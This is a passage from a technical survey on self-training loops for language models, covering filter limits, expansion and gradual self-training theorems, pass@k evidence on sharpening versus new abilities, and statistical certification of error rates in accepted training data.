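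Filtering and variety can also complement each other. *Stabilizing Instruction Supervision for Instruct-TTS via Controllable Diversification and Drift Filtering* (Geng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a single-round experiment on speech synthesis. One language model turned style labels into spoken-style instructions, and another rejected those that changed the meaning. Accuracy in following test instructions was 56.4 per cent with the full method, 48.9 per cent without the filter, and 51.8 per cent without the step that enforced varied wording.

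### Why a filter can't restore what the model never writes

A filter acts only on answers the model has written. The selection formula multiplies an answer's current probability by its acceptance rate, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero even if the filter would always accept it.

Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has the same effect in practice. If a correct method appears once in a million attempts and the developer makes 100 attempts per problem, the chance of seeing it is one in ten thousand. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* likewise argues that changes to sampling, such as a higher temperature, can't recover a strategy whose probability has vanished during training.

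A missing answer has to come from a source other than the filter, such as a human-written solution, a hint, another model or data saved from an earlier round. Training on related problems may also make the answer more likely, but that improvement comes from the model's ability to generalize.

Saving old data takes the fewest resources of these options, but if each round's data is simply added to the pool, the saved examples become a smaller and smaller share of it. After 100 rounds of equal size, the first batch makes up 1 per cent of the pool, and a biased filter has shaped most of the rest. A developer has to give rare examples a fixed share of every training set to keep them influential.

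## Can the loop learn what the first model did not cover?

When a filter rejects every answer to a problem, the next training set contains nothing about that problem. The model can still improve on it, but only because all problems share the same parameters. Training on accepted solutions therefore also changes how the model answers the problems it failed. Whether it answers them better depends on how closely they resemble the problems with accepted solutions. For classifiers, several theorems state this condition precisely. For language models, the evidence comes from experiments, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

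### Expansion

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, study a new classifier that learns from an older one's labels, some of which are wrong. They call two inputs neighbours if small changes, such as cropping a picture or altering its pixels slightly, can turn both into the same input. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains the members of V and all their neighbours. A class i with input distribution P_i has *(a, c)-expansion* if every set V with P_i(V) ≤ a satisfies

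```
P_i(N(V))  ≥  min( c · P_i(V), 1 )
```

Every small set must therefore have a neighbourhood at least c times its own size.

For example, suppose a class has ten equally likely inputs arranged in a circle, and each input's neighbours are the two nearest on either side. Each input's neighbourhood has five members, itself included, so c = 5 for single inputs. Suppose the old classifier labels nine of the ten correctly. If the new classifier copies all ten labels, five inputs (the mislabelled one and its four neighbours) have a neighbour with a different label. If it corrects the mistake, all neighbours agree and only one label differs from the old classifier's. Training that penalizes both kinds of disagreement will therefore favour the correction, unless the penalty for inconsistent neighbours is very small.

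The theorem requires that fewer than a third of the labels in each class are wrong and that c is above 3 for sets up to that size. Then

```
new error  ≤  2/(c − 1) · old error  +  2c/(c − 1) · μ
```

Here μ is the share of inputs that a small change can move into another class, and the c in this formula can't exceed one over the largest share of wrong labels in any class. In the circle, c = 5, so if the classes are well separated, the new classifier makes at most half as many errors. Errors that cluster together are harder to correct than scattered ones. If two adjacent inputs had wrong labels, their joint neighbourhood would have only six members, which would lower c to 3, and the theorem would no longer apply.

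Expansion is a property of all possible inputs, not of the training set. Training examples are usually too far apart to be neighbours, so the classifier has to be consistent on inputs it never sees during training.

### When only some inputs have accepted answers

Wei and colleagues assume that every input has a label. Counting rejected inputs as wrongly labelled would satisfy this assumption, but the filter would then have to accept answers to more than two-thirds of the inputs in each class. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) does not require every input to have a label.

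Within one class, let S be the inputs with an accepted label and T the inputs without one. A share α of the labels in S is wrong, and S_good contains the inputs whose labels are right. The condition is now that any sizeable part of T has enough neighbours in S_good. For every set U of inputs from T,

```
P(N(U) | S_good)  >  c · P(U | T)      whenever  P(U | T) > q
```

Let d be the share of S on which the new classifier disagrees with the accepted labels, and v the share of T on which it gives an input and one of its neighbours different labels. The simplest bound that Lang and colleagues prove is

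```
error on T  ≤  v  +  max( q, d / (c · (1 − α)) )
```

Suppose the classifier is wrong on a set U in T and gives the neighbours of U the same wrong label. Some of those neighbours have correct accepted labels, so the classifier disagrees with the training data on them. These correctly labelled neighbours make up at least c·(1 − α)·P(U | T) of S, and that fraction can't exceed d. A classifier that fits the accepted labels well therefore can't be wrong on much of T.

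Suppose the accepted set has a precision of 93 per cent, the classifier reproduces 98 per cent of the accepted labels, v is 1 per cent and q is zero. The error on inputs without accepted answers is then at most 3.2 per cent with c = 1, 5.3 per cent with c = 0.5 and 22.5 per cent with c = 0.1. With c = 0.02, the formula gives more than 100 per cent, which is no guarantee.

### A region with no accepted neighbours

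In the next example, the filter has accepted correct answers to eight inputs and rejected all answers to four others. Lines connect neighbours.

```
accepted:    1   2     3   4     5   6     7   8
              \ /       \ /       \ /
rejected:      A         B         C         D
```

Without D, each of the rejected inputs A, B and C makes up a third of T, and its neighbours make up a quarter of the accepted inputs, a ratio of 0.75. The ratio is the same for each pair and for all three together, so c can be anything below 0.75. A classifier that fits every accepted label and gives neighbours the same label must label A, B and C correctly.

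D has no accepted neighbours, so including it makes c zero and the bound useless. We could exempt sets as small as D by setting q to one quarter. The larger sets then allow a c of nearly 0.5, but the bound can't fall below 25 per cent, which is D's share of the rejected inputs. More data about inputs 1 to 8 wouldn't change this.

Which inputs count as close also depends on how the model represents them. Lang and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews labelled by a crude rule, which marked a review as positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it did the reverse, and otherwise left it unlabelled. A classifier that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly from those two words alone, and it then learns nothing about the unlabelled reviews. The researchers instead trained a linear classifier on numerical representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained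 language model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. Its highest error on the unlabelled reviews in five runs was 16 per cent for negative reviews and 29 per cent for positive ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

With the measured values of c, the simple bound gives 84 and 58 per cent even before adding v. A sharper version gives 37 and 33 per cent, because it allows for disagreements that correct wrong accepted labels and so are not evidence of mistakes elsewhere.

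These theorems assume that neighbours have the same correct label. Two similar maths problems share a method of solution but usually have different answers. For language models, expansion is therefore a plausible explanation of how accepted examples help with rejected ones, but not a guarantee that they will.

### Reaching further in small steps

The model may still learn D over several rounds. If D is a neighbour of C and the model learns to answer C correctly, the filter can accept C in the next round, which gives D an accepted neighbour. The model's later labels then depend on its earlier ones, so mistakes can also spread from neighbour to neighbour.

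Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyse this process, which they call *gradual self-training*. The data change slowly over T steps, and only the starting data have true labels. At each step, the current classifier labels the new data, and the next classifier trains on those labels. The classifiers are linear, with weights of length at most R, and training tries to keep every input at least 1/R from the boundary between the classes. Between steps, no input moves by more than ρ, which is smaller than 1/R. If L_t is the loss at step t, which lies between 0 and 1, then

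```
L_(t+1)  ≤  2/(1 − ρR) · L_t  +  α*  +  (sampling error of order 1/√n)
```

Here α* is the loss of the best possible classifier on the new data, and n is the number of unlabelled examples per step. The factor in front of L_t is always at least 2, so the bound grows exponentially. If ρR = 0.2, a perfect classifier exists at every step, and data are unlimited, then the factor is 2.5, and a starting loss of 0.1 per cent can grow to at most 10 per cent after five steps and 61 per cent after seven. After eight steps the bound exceeds 100 per cent. Under the same assumptions, a classifier that starts with zero loss stays at zero.

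Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the loss doubles every two steps, up to a limit, even with unlimited data, so the exponential growth isn't just a weakness of the proof. But training directly on the final data can be worse. In another of their cases, a classifier with no loss at the start is wrong on every example two steps later, and self-training on the final data alone can't repair it.

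One test of gradual self-training used American high school yearbook photographs labelled by gender. A model trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was 98 per cent accurate on that period and 75 per cent accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised the latter figure to 77 per cent, while self-training gradually through the intermediate years raised it to 84 per cent. Without regularization, which here includes limits on the size of the weights, the gradual method also reached only 77 per cent. A model's predictions already match the labels it has just produced, so without such a limit training does little to change those predictions.

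Gradual self-training also depends on how the data change. In a separate experiment, it did not help when the researchers mixed in more images from the final data at each step, because each new image was still far from the old ones. By analogy, gradually adding very hard problems differs from making the problems slightly harder each round.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one in which errors add up instead of multiplying:

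```
final loss  ≤  ε_0  +  O( T·Δ + T/√n )  +  Õ( 1/√(nT) )
```

ε_0 is the starting loss and Δ is the average distance between consecutive data distributions, so T·Δ is the length of the whole path. The O and Õ hide constants, and the Õ also hides logarithms. The improvement comes from showing that each step adds a loss of at most the order of the distance moved plus a sampling error. More steps increase one sampling term and reduce the other, so the bound is lowest at some intermediate number of steps, and it favours the shortest path. Wang and colleagues' experiments on four data sets agree with both predictions.

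However, this bound doesn't show that self-training helps. By one of the lemmas behind it, any fixed classifier's loss on two distributions differs by at most a constant times the distance between them. The first classifier, left unchanged, therefore has a final loss of at most ε_0 plus a term of order T·Δ. The theorem limits how much harm gradual self-training can do. The evidence that it does better than leaving the first classifier unchanged comes from experiments like the one with yearbook photographs.

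### Longer sums, one step at a time

Nayoung Lee and colleagues applied the idea to small transformers in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025). They first trained a model on correct sums of short numbers. In each later round the model solved slightly longer sums, and the researchers added its answers to the training data. Models that started with numbers of up to 10 digits learned to add numbers of 100 digits, though the researchers never gave them correct answers for the longer sums.

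On some tasks, small errors built up over the rounds until accuracy suddenly collapsed. A calculation, not taken from their paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose each round's increase in length adds 0.1 percentage points of new error and multiplies the error rate in the previous round's labels by 1.5. The error rate is then 1.3 per cent after five rounds, 11 per cent after ten and 87 per cent after fifteen, so someone who stopped checking after the fifth round would have little warning.

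A filter multiplies the share of wrong labels by roughly b/a when that share is small. If it accepts wrong answers at half the rate of right ones, the growth factor in this example falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the error never exceeds 0.4 per cent. Even an inaccurate filter is enough if it brings the growth factor below 1.

Lee and colleagues used two filters that don't need an answer key. One rejected answers that were much shorter than the others for problems of similar size, because the models often dropped digits. This filter can't detect a wrong digit in an answer of the right length. The other filter trained several models from different random starting points and kept the answers that most of them agreed on. If five models each independently got 10 per cent of sums wrong, a majority would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Mistakes that all the models make would still pass.

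These results depend on the structure of arithmetic. An 11-digit sum uses the same procedure as a 10-digit sum, with one more step, so each new length is close to the last. The equivalent of one more digit is much less clear for mathematical proofs or medical questions.

### Do language models gain new abilities or only use old ones more often?

A language model's accuracy on a single attempt can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now more often writes solutions it previously wrote once in fifty attempts. Researchers try to separate the two by measuring pass@k for large k. If the first model solves a problem at least once in many attempts, it could already produce the solution before further training.

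*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with rewards based on checking their answers. Across several model families, training algorithms and types of task, the trained models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each (small k), but the original models solved more when allowed many (large k).

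Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found the same crossover in a small self-training loop with an exact verifier. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model received two examples of a text transformation, such as turning a full name into initials, and wrote a short program to reproduce it. An interpreter tested the program on further examples, and the model trained only on programs that passed. The loop used no larger model. The table compares results on two sets of 200 tasks for the first model and the model after two rounds of self-training.

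| | Easier tasks: pass@8 | pass@64 | Harder tasks: pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The first model was ahead at pass@64 in all four training runs, on both sets. The gains in pass@8 also shrank in the second round, from 7.2 to 1.9 percentage points on the easier tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones.

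Such a crossover appears whenever training makes some solutions more common and others rarer. Suppose the first model solves each of two problems in 5 per cent of its attempts, and the trained model solves one in 50 per cent and the other in 0.5 per cent. Average pass@8 rises from 34 to 52 per cent, while average pass@64 falls from 96 to 64 per cent.

The average number of different accepted programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05, even though the trained model solved fewer tasks in 64 attempts. A developer who checks only the variety of the accepted training data could miss this narrowing.

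*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, is the main evidence that the loop can learn what the first model did not cover. They ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks. They penalized the model for moving too far from a reference model, and periodically reset that reference to a newer version of the model being trained. Pass@k rose at every k they tested, and the trained model solved some problems on which the original model failed every time. It also learned to colour graphs larger than those in its training data.

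Strozzi objects that a score of zero may only mean too few attempts or too few tasks. In the text-transformation experiment, some types of task looked impossible in samples of three to five tasks, but larger samples gave success rates of 5 to 38 per cent. On a single problem, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time. The objection weakens any claim that a particular ability is entirely new, but it doesn't explain why pass@k would rise at every k.

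The two sides also studied different kinds of training. Strozzi ran two rounds, trained each model only on the newest accepted programs, and did nothing to encourage unusual attempts. Strozzi accepts that the result may be specific to that setup. Fithian and colleagues trained on deliberately varied solutions and showed that narrowing isn't inevitable.

For a self-training loop, whether an ability counts as new matters less than whether the model can use it in the next round. Suppose training raises a solution's probability from one in 100,000 to one in 20. The original model could in principle have produced the solution, but the filter can accept it regularly, and the model can learn from it, only after training. The crossover suggests that training can also do the reverse, making solutions that the developer could have found too rare to find.

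### Adding new problems with a formal verifier

A loop with a fixed set of problems can run out of accepted solutions to learn from. *Propose, Solve, Verify* uses a language model to write new programming problems, each as a formal specification of what the program must do. The solver, a 3-billion-parameter model, makes ten attempts at each problem, and the verifier accepts a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification. Each round of training restarts from the original solver and uses at most one accepted solution per problem. The problem-writing model receives examples labelled by how often the solver succeeds on them, along with instructions to write equal numbers of easy, medium, hard and currently impossible problems.

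The table gives results on 274 problems that also served as the starting set. The loop used the problems themselves but no human-written solutions.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus, an earlier system that uses worked examples in the prompt | 24.1% | 63.4% |
| Training on verified solutions to the original problems | 34.5% | 63.4% |
| Training on new problems as well | 65.6% | 80.1% |
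| The same, but keeping unverified solutions | 31.8% | 60.7% |

Training on the original problems alone gave a higher pass@1 than AlphaVerus but the same pass@10, which is what sharpening would produce. The two methods used different prompts, so this comparison is rough. Adding new problems raised both measures, with pass@10 rising by 17 points. That gain came mostly from problems that the solver would otherwise usually have failed in all ten attempts. This is good evidence that training on accepted solutions to some problems can help the model solve others for which the filter had accepted nothing.

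The loop with new problems also helped on problems outside the starting set. On a separate set of basic programming problems, it reached 25.3 per cent at pass@1 and 41.5 per cent at pass@10, compared with 11.0 and 31.2 per cent for training on the original problems alone. On a harder set, the gain at pass@1 was smaller, from 11.0 to 16.2 per cent, and the difference at pass@10 was not statistically significant.

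The variety of the new problems mattered more than precise control of their difficulty. When the model was given the same examples each time it wrote new problems, fewer of the problems were distinct, and pass@1 on the original set fell from 65.6 to 55.0 per cent. Removing the difficulty labels lowered pass@1 only to 60.2 per cent. The labels gave only weak control over difficulty, since the solver succeeded in 55 per cent of its attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36 per cent at those meant to be hard.

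The experiment measured pass@k only up to k = 10, so it can't rule out a crossover at much larger k. It does show that some forms of self-training can get past the limits of a loop with fixed problems.

### From easy puzzles to hard ones without an answer key

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this generalization remains when the model has to judge its own answers. The study used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The puzzles get harder with more people. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, judged each of its solutions several times, and training favoured those it usually judged correct over those it usually judged wrong.

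The table gives accuracy by the number of people in the puzzle. No method used training puzzles with more than five people, so the results for six to eight people show how well each method generalizes to larger puzzles.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round on 2–3 people | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
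| Own verdicts, three rounds on 2–3 people | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| Answer key, one round on 2–3 people | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| Answer key, 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

When the model filtered its outputs using only its own verdicts, it doubled its accuracy on puzzles larger than any it had trained on. Filtering with the answer key nearly tripled that accuracy. Training on small puzzles and then larger ones also worked better than mixing both from the start, which reached at most 41.1 per cent accuracy overall with the model's own verdicts. This fits the case for small steps, but training in stages also gave the model a second round, which could explain some of the difference.

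The gain looks mostly like sharpening. Qi and colleagues report that single-attempt accuracy rose while pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, stayed largely unchanged. A model that solves a large puzzle in one attempt out of ten already has the method and only needs to use it more reliably.

The gap between the model's own verdicts and the answer key also varied with model size and method. The 12-billion-parameter version rose from 47.5 to 52.8 per cent when it revised its solutions in response to its own criticism and training favoured revisions that turned a rejected answer into an accepted one. One round with the answer key gave 53.6 per cent. The 1-billion-parameter version gained nothing overall from the same self-revision method and often turned correct solutions into wrong ones.

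The timing of outside information made a large difference. When the 4-billion-parameter model used its own verdicts on the small puzzles and the answer key on those with four or five people, it reached 53.3 per cent, as much as with the key in both rounds. With the two swapped, it reached at most 48.0 per cent. The model's own verdicts were good enough for the puzzles it could already mostly solve, so a developer with few checked answers would do better to save them for the harder ones.

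## Can statistics certify the share of wrong examples that get through?

If people check a random sample of the accepted outputs, a developer can calculate an upper limit on the share of all accepted outputs that are wrong, without assuming anything about how the model or the filter works. But the limit applies only to the batch that was sampled, and a self-training loop produces a new batch every round.

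### Certifying one threshold

Suppose a confidence filter accepts every answer that scores above 0.9, and the developer will tolerate at most 2 per cent wrong answers among those accepted. This limit is the *budget*. The developer has people check a random sample of the accepted answers, then calculates the highest error rate that is plausible given the errors in the sample. The threshold passes if this upper bound is within the budget.

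The calculation is simplest when the checkers find no errors. If the true error rate were above 2 per cent, the chance that n independent answers were all correct would be below 0.98^n, which first falls under 5 per cent at n = 149:

```
0.98^148 = 0.0503        0.98^149 = 0.0493
```

A sample of 149 answers, all correct, certifies the budget with 95 per cent confidence. A test that allows one error needs 236 answers, and one that allows two needs 313. The developer has to choose the test in advance, because adding labels until the sample passes gives extra chances to pass by luck.

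Good filters often fail this test. A filter with a true error rate of 1 per cent, half the budget, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 149 checks without an error. The 149 checks must also all be on answers the filter accepted, so if people label the outputs before filtering and the filter accepts a tenth of them, the developer needs about 1,490 labels.

### Trying several thresholds

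A developer usually wants the loosest threshold that keeps errors within the allowed rate, and must test many thresholds to find it. If 40 unrelated filters each have an error rate just above 2 per cent and each is tested on its own sample of 149 answers, the chance that at least one passes is 87 per cent.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once. For each threshold, it uses labeled examples to test the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the allowed level. The procedure limits the chance of even one false rejection, so the developer may use any threshold whose hypothesis was rejected, including the one that accepts the most examples.

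The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 per cent by the number of thresholds. With 40 thresholds, a test that finds no errors needs 331 accepted answers instead of 149. *Fixed-sequence testing* avoids the extra labels. The developer starts with the strictest threshold, tests each at the full 5 per cent level, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent. The developer must set the order before seeing the labels.

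### How much does the filter accept?

A filter that accepts almost nothing can meet any limit on the share of wrong examples, so a useful method must also accept a large share of the correct answers. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares each new answer's uncertainty score with the scores of answers known to be wrong. If few of the known wrong answers scored as low as the new one, that is evidence the new answer is right. A standard rule for multiple tests then sets the cutoff. The table gives averages over 1,000 repetitions.

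| Model and task | Wrong before filtering | Target | Wrong among accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 35.9% | 10% | 9.9% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, general knowledge | 18.2% | 10% | 10.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, maths | 5.2% | 5% | 4.7% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, maths | 6.2% | 5% | 4.8% | 47.6% |

The two maths models have similar accuracy on the same problems, but the filter accepts twice as many answers from one as from the other. The difference arises because the DeepSeek model's right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart. The guarantee limits only the *expected* share of wrong answers, so an individual accepted set can exceed the target. Many sets probably do exceed it, since the averages are so close to the target.

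*Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves bounds on error and coverage over several rounds. In each round, a classifier trains on human-labelled data, and a separate set of human labels determines the confidence threshold. The classifier labels every point above the threshold, and those points leave the pool. People then label a few more points, and a new classifier handles the rest.

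Their bound on the overall error is the average error on the validation labels, plus terms that shrink with more labels and grow with the flexibility of the classifier and its confidence score. On the order of 1/ε² validation labels per round are enough to keep the excess error below ε. With too few, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the true error exceeds the estimate by more than ε. The 149-label test needs fewer labels because it only has to rule out a high error rate when no errors appear, but a filter that operates close to its budget needs a precise measurement.

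Their experiments show how much this can reduce coverage. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of pictures in 200 classes, the error budget was 10 per cent. With 2,000 validation labels, the system labelled nothing. With 10,000, it labelled 44 per cent of the pool, but 13.4 per cent of those labels were wrong. Adding a safety margin to the error estimates lowered the error to 9.0 per cent and the coverage to 32 per cent.

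But a poor classifier can still label a lot of data correctly. In one example, the two classes form concentric circles, and any straight-line classifier is wrong half the time. By labelling only the regions where the classifier was reliable and then refitting, the system labelled nearly the whole pool with less than 1 per cent error.

This system never adds the machine-labelled points to its training set, so its labelling mistakes can't influence the next classifier. For that reason, the result is not a guarantee for self-training.

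### Certifying synthetic examples one input at a time

*Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to synthetic training data. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use past errors to give guarantees about new cases. A generator writes several variants of each real example, and a judge that needs little compute scores all of them. A more reliable judge also scores the variants of the examples in a small calibration set.

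For each calibration example, the method finds the lowest cutoff on the easily computed score that lets through no more than a permitted number of bad variants. In the simplest version, with 100 calibration examples and a 90 per cent guarantee, the filter uses the 91st smallest of these cutoffs for every new example. The cutoff a new example needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the filter's cutoff is strict enough for it.

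This guarantee applies to inputs and is much weaker than a limit of 10 per cent on wrong examples. Suppose the permitted number of bad variants is zero, and each of 100 inputs has five variants. The filter could accept five bad variants for each of 10 inputs and one good variant for each of the other 90. It would meet the guarantee, although 36 per cent of the accepted variants would be bad.

In one test, Wu and colleagues started with 853 descriptions of symptoms and had GPT-4.1 nano add five sentences to each. Gemini-2.5-flash scored all the additions, and the more capable Gemini-2.5-pro scored 500 of them as the reference. The guarantee therefore limits disagreement with Gemini-2.5-pro, which may itself make mistakes. On this and two other text tasks, classifiers trained on the filtered data did up to 3 percentage points better than classifiers trained without synthetic data.

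A test with pictures of arctic foxes and toucans compared two cutoffs for filtering synthetic pictures: a single cutoff for all inputs, and one that adapts to each input by giving more weight to similar calibration examples. The classifier's accuracy was 78.6 per cent without synthetic pictures and 80.2 per cent with unfiltered ones. It rose to 82.3 per cent with the adaptive cutoff but fell to 76.3 per cent with the single cutoff. These are averages of only five runs, and the standard deviation for the single cutoff was 5.5 points. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that a filter can meet its guarantee on average while filtering some inputs poorly.

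### A self-training loop with a certified filter

*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) puts a certificate inside a self-training loop. The model is a judge, not a text generator. It reads the record of an AI agent's attempt at a task, such as making a booking on a website, and estimates the probability that the agent succeeded. One round of the method, CertHarvest, works as follows.

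1. People label the outcomes of attempts at a set of calibration tasks, which the researchers split into two halves.
2. The first half determines a score below which, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 10 per cent of attempts were in fact successes.
3. The judge scores a pool of unlabelled attempts, and every attempt below the cutoff enters the training set as a failure.
4. The researchers fine-tune the judge on these labels and its earlier data.
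5. The second half of the calibration tasks certifies the new judge, and a separate set of test tasks checks the result.

Labels from the judge never enter the calibration or test data. If no cutoff passes in step 2, the loop doesn't train on anything. This happened when a judge trained on other kinds of task was weak on tool-use dialogues.

The usual certificate would be unreliable here, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In one collection, 520 attempts at 13 terminal tasks contained about as much information as 30 independent attempts. In another, the standard method certified a cutoff covering 98 per cent of attempts, with an error limit of 20 per cent. When Gan and colleagues resampled whole tasks, the error exceeded that limit 17.5 per cent of the time instead of the promised 5 per cent. A language model's repeated answers to the same question would cause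 the same problem, so a developer should sample questions as well as answers.

Their certificate therefore resamples tasks. Its guarantee is approximate and improves as the number of tasks grows. It is not proven for small samples, but in simulations with as few as 20 tasks it failed in at most 1 per cent of trials. Methods with exact guarantees could not certify anything on any of the seven collections.

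The table lists all six harvests. "Certified coverage" is the share of test attempts that the judge can reject within the 10 per cent budget. The first row is a pilot that used all the calibration tasks to set the cutoff.

| Collection and round | Attempts harvested | Wrong labels | Certified coverage before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live websites, pilot round | 437 of 914 | 4.1% | 57.5% | 58.5% |
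| Live websites, round 1 | 262 of 914 | 0.8% | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| Live websites, round 2 | 336 of 914 | 2.4% | 58.5% | 46.5% |
| Tool-use dialogues, round 1 | 296 of 2,200 | 0% | 29.3% | 34.3% |
| Tool-use dialogues, round 2 | 338 of 2,200 | 0.3% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| Simple web tasks, round 1 | 837 of 1,296 | 0.2% | 83.0% | 82.0% |

Every harvest stayed well within the budget. But six harvests are too few to test a 95 per cent guarantee, since a method that failed a third of the time would still have about a 9 per cent chance of staying within the budget all six times. The task is also easier than it may appear, because only 16 per cent of the test attempts in the last collection succeeded, so calling every attempt a failure would give an error rate of only 16 per cent.

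### Why a certificate expires

A certificate from one round is weak evidence about the next, because training changes the model and therefore its mix of outputs. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) measured the accuracy of training labels that a model assembled from its answers to smaller parts of each problem. On a route-finding task, accuracy fell from 99.1 per cent in the first round to 93.8 per cent in the twelfth. The problems also grew larger each round, so the change in the model wasn't the only cause. Still, a first-round certificate that at most 2 per cent of labels were wrong would have badly understated the 6.2 per cent error rate in round twelve. On a task with Bash, a command language, accuracy fell from 90.6 to 80.6 per cent in three rounds.

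If training makes the model overconfident, a fixed threshold can fail even when the questions stay the same. The simplest fix is to label a fresh sample each round and retest the threshold.

By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each of ten tests has a 5 per cent chance of certifying a bad set, the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 50 per cent. To keep the total at 5 per cent, the developer allows each test 0.5 per cent, which raises the number of error-free labels needed per round from 149 to 263. A hundred rounds would need 377 labels each. The bound holds even though each model depends on the previous ones, as long as each round's sample is new.

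Reusing labels breaks this argument. If the same 263 labelled questions set the threshold every round, they influence which outputs the next model trains on, so they are no longer an independent test of that model. The second half of Gan and colleagues' calibration tasks avoids this problem as long as nobody uses its results to make a choice. The team considered using calibration results to decide when to stop training, but found them too noisy. On live websites, certified coverage on the calibration tasks went from 51 to 39 to 49 per cent over two rounds, while on the test tasks it went from 57.5 to 58.5 to 46.5 per cent.

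Old labels can sometimes remain useful with different weights. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the fact that a developer knows how likely each output is under both the old and the new model:

```
new error rate  =  average over old outputs of  [ p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x) ] · (1 if y is wrong, else 0)
```

The estimate becomes unreliable if the old and new models differ too much. Suppose a type of answer made up 1 per cent of the old model's outputs but makes up half of the new model's. Out of 1,000 old labels, about 10 would determine half of the estimate, and a single error among them would add 5 percentage points to it. Answers that the old model never gave would not count.

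Prinster and colleagues therefore cap the ratio by randomly rejecting some of the new model's outputs so that none is more than β times as likely as before. The labels determine how large β can be. They also point out that a developer who estimates the risk of many candidates and picks the least restrictive one that looks safe tends to pick one whose estimated risk is too low. Their method corrects for this, but its guarantee covers only the expected risk.

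In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to bound risk with high probability in each round. Data from earlier rounds are not independent, because each model determined what data the next one received. Computing the exact weights would require summing over every possible ordering of the data, so the method approximates them. Its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of many rounds, and the method needs a safe fallback model.

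These methods assume that only the mix of outputs changes, not whether a given output is correct. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls this kind of change *multistep feedback covariate shift*. The assumption is reasonable for maths problems, but less so for questions about current events.

### A low average can hide a bad region

Even with a valid certificate that at most 2 per cent of accepted examples are wrong, a group of inputs that supplies 2 per cent of the accepted set could have only wrong answers. The hard inputs in the earlier example had a milder form of this problem.

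A developer can certify regions separately, for example by subject or difficulty, but this takes many more labels. With 20 regions and ten rounds there are 200 tests, each with a permitted failure rate of 0.025 per cent.

| What the certificate covers | Error-free labels per test | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| one accepted set | 149 | 149 |
| one accepted set in each of ten rounds | 263 | 2,630 |
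| 20 regions in each of ten rounds | 411 | 82,200 |

Most of the increase comes from the number of tests, because each test needs less than three times as many labels as the first. The developer also has to sample within each region. If a region supplies one in a thousand accepted answers, a plain random sample would need about 411,000 labels to include 411 from that region.

A useful guarantee for each single input is impossible without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows this for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown number, such as a patient's response to a drug. If inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data, must give intervals of infinite average length. This is because the data almost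 never contain the same input twice, and the outcome could change suddenly between one input and its neighbours.

They then consider a weaker guarantee, which covers every group that contains at least a given share of the inputs. They prove that no method can do essentially better than the trivial one of making the average guarantee strict enough to hold even if all the errors fall in one group. To limit a filter's error to 2 per cent in every group that supplies at least a tenth of the accepted set, this method would require an overall error of 0.2 per cent, and so 1,497 error-free labels. Covering every group that supplies at least 1 per cent would take 14,978 labels.

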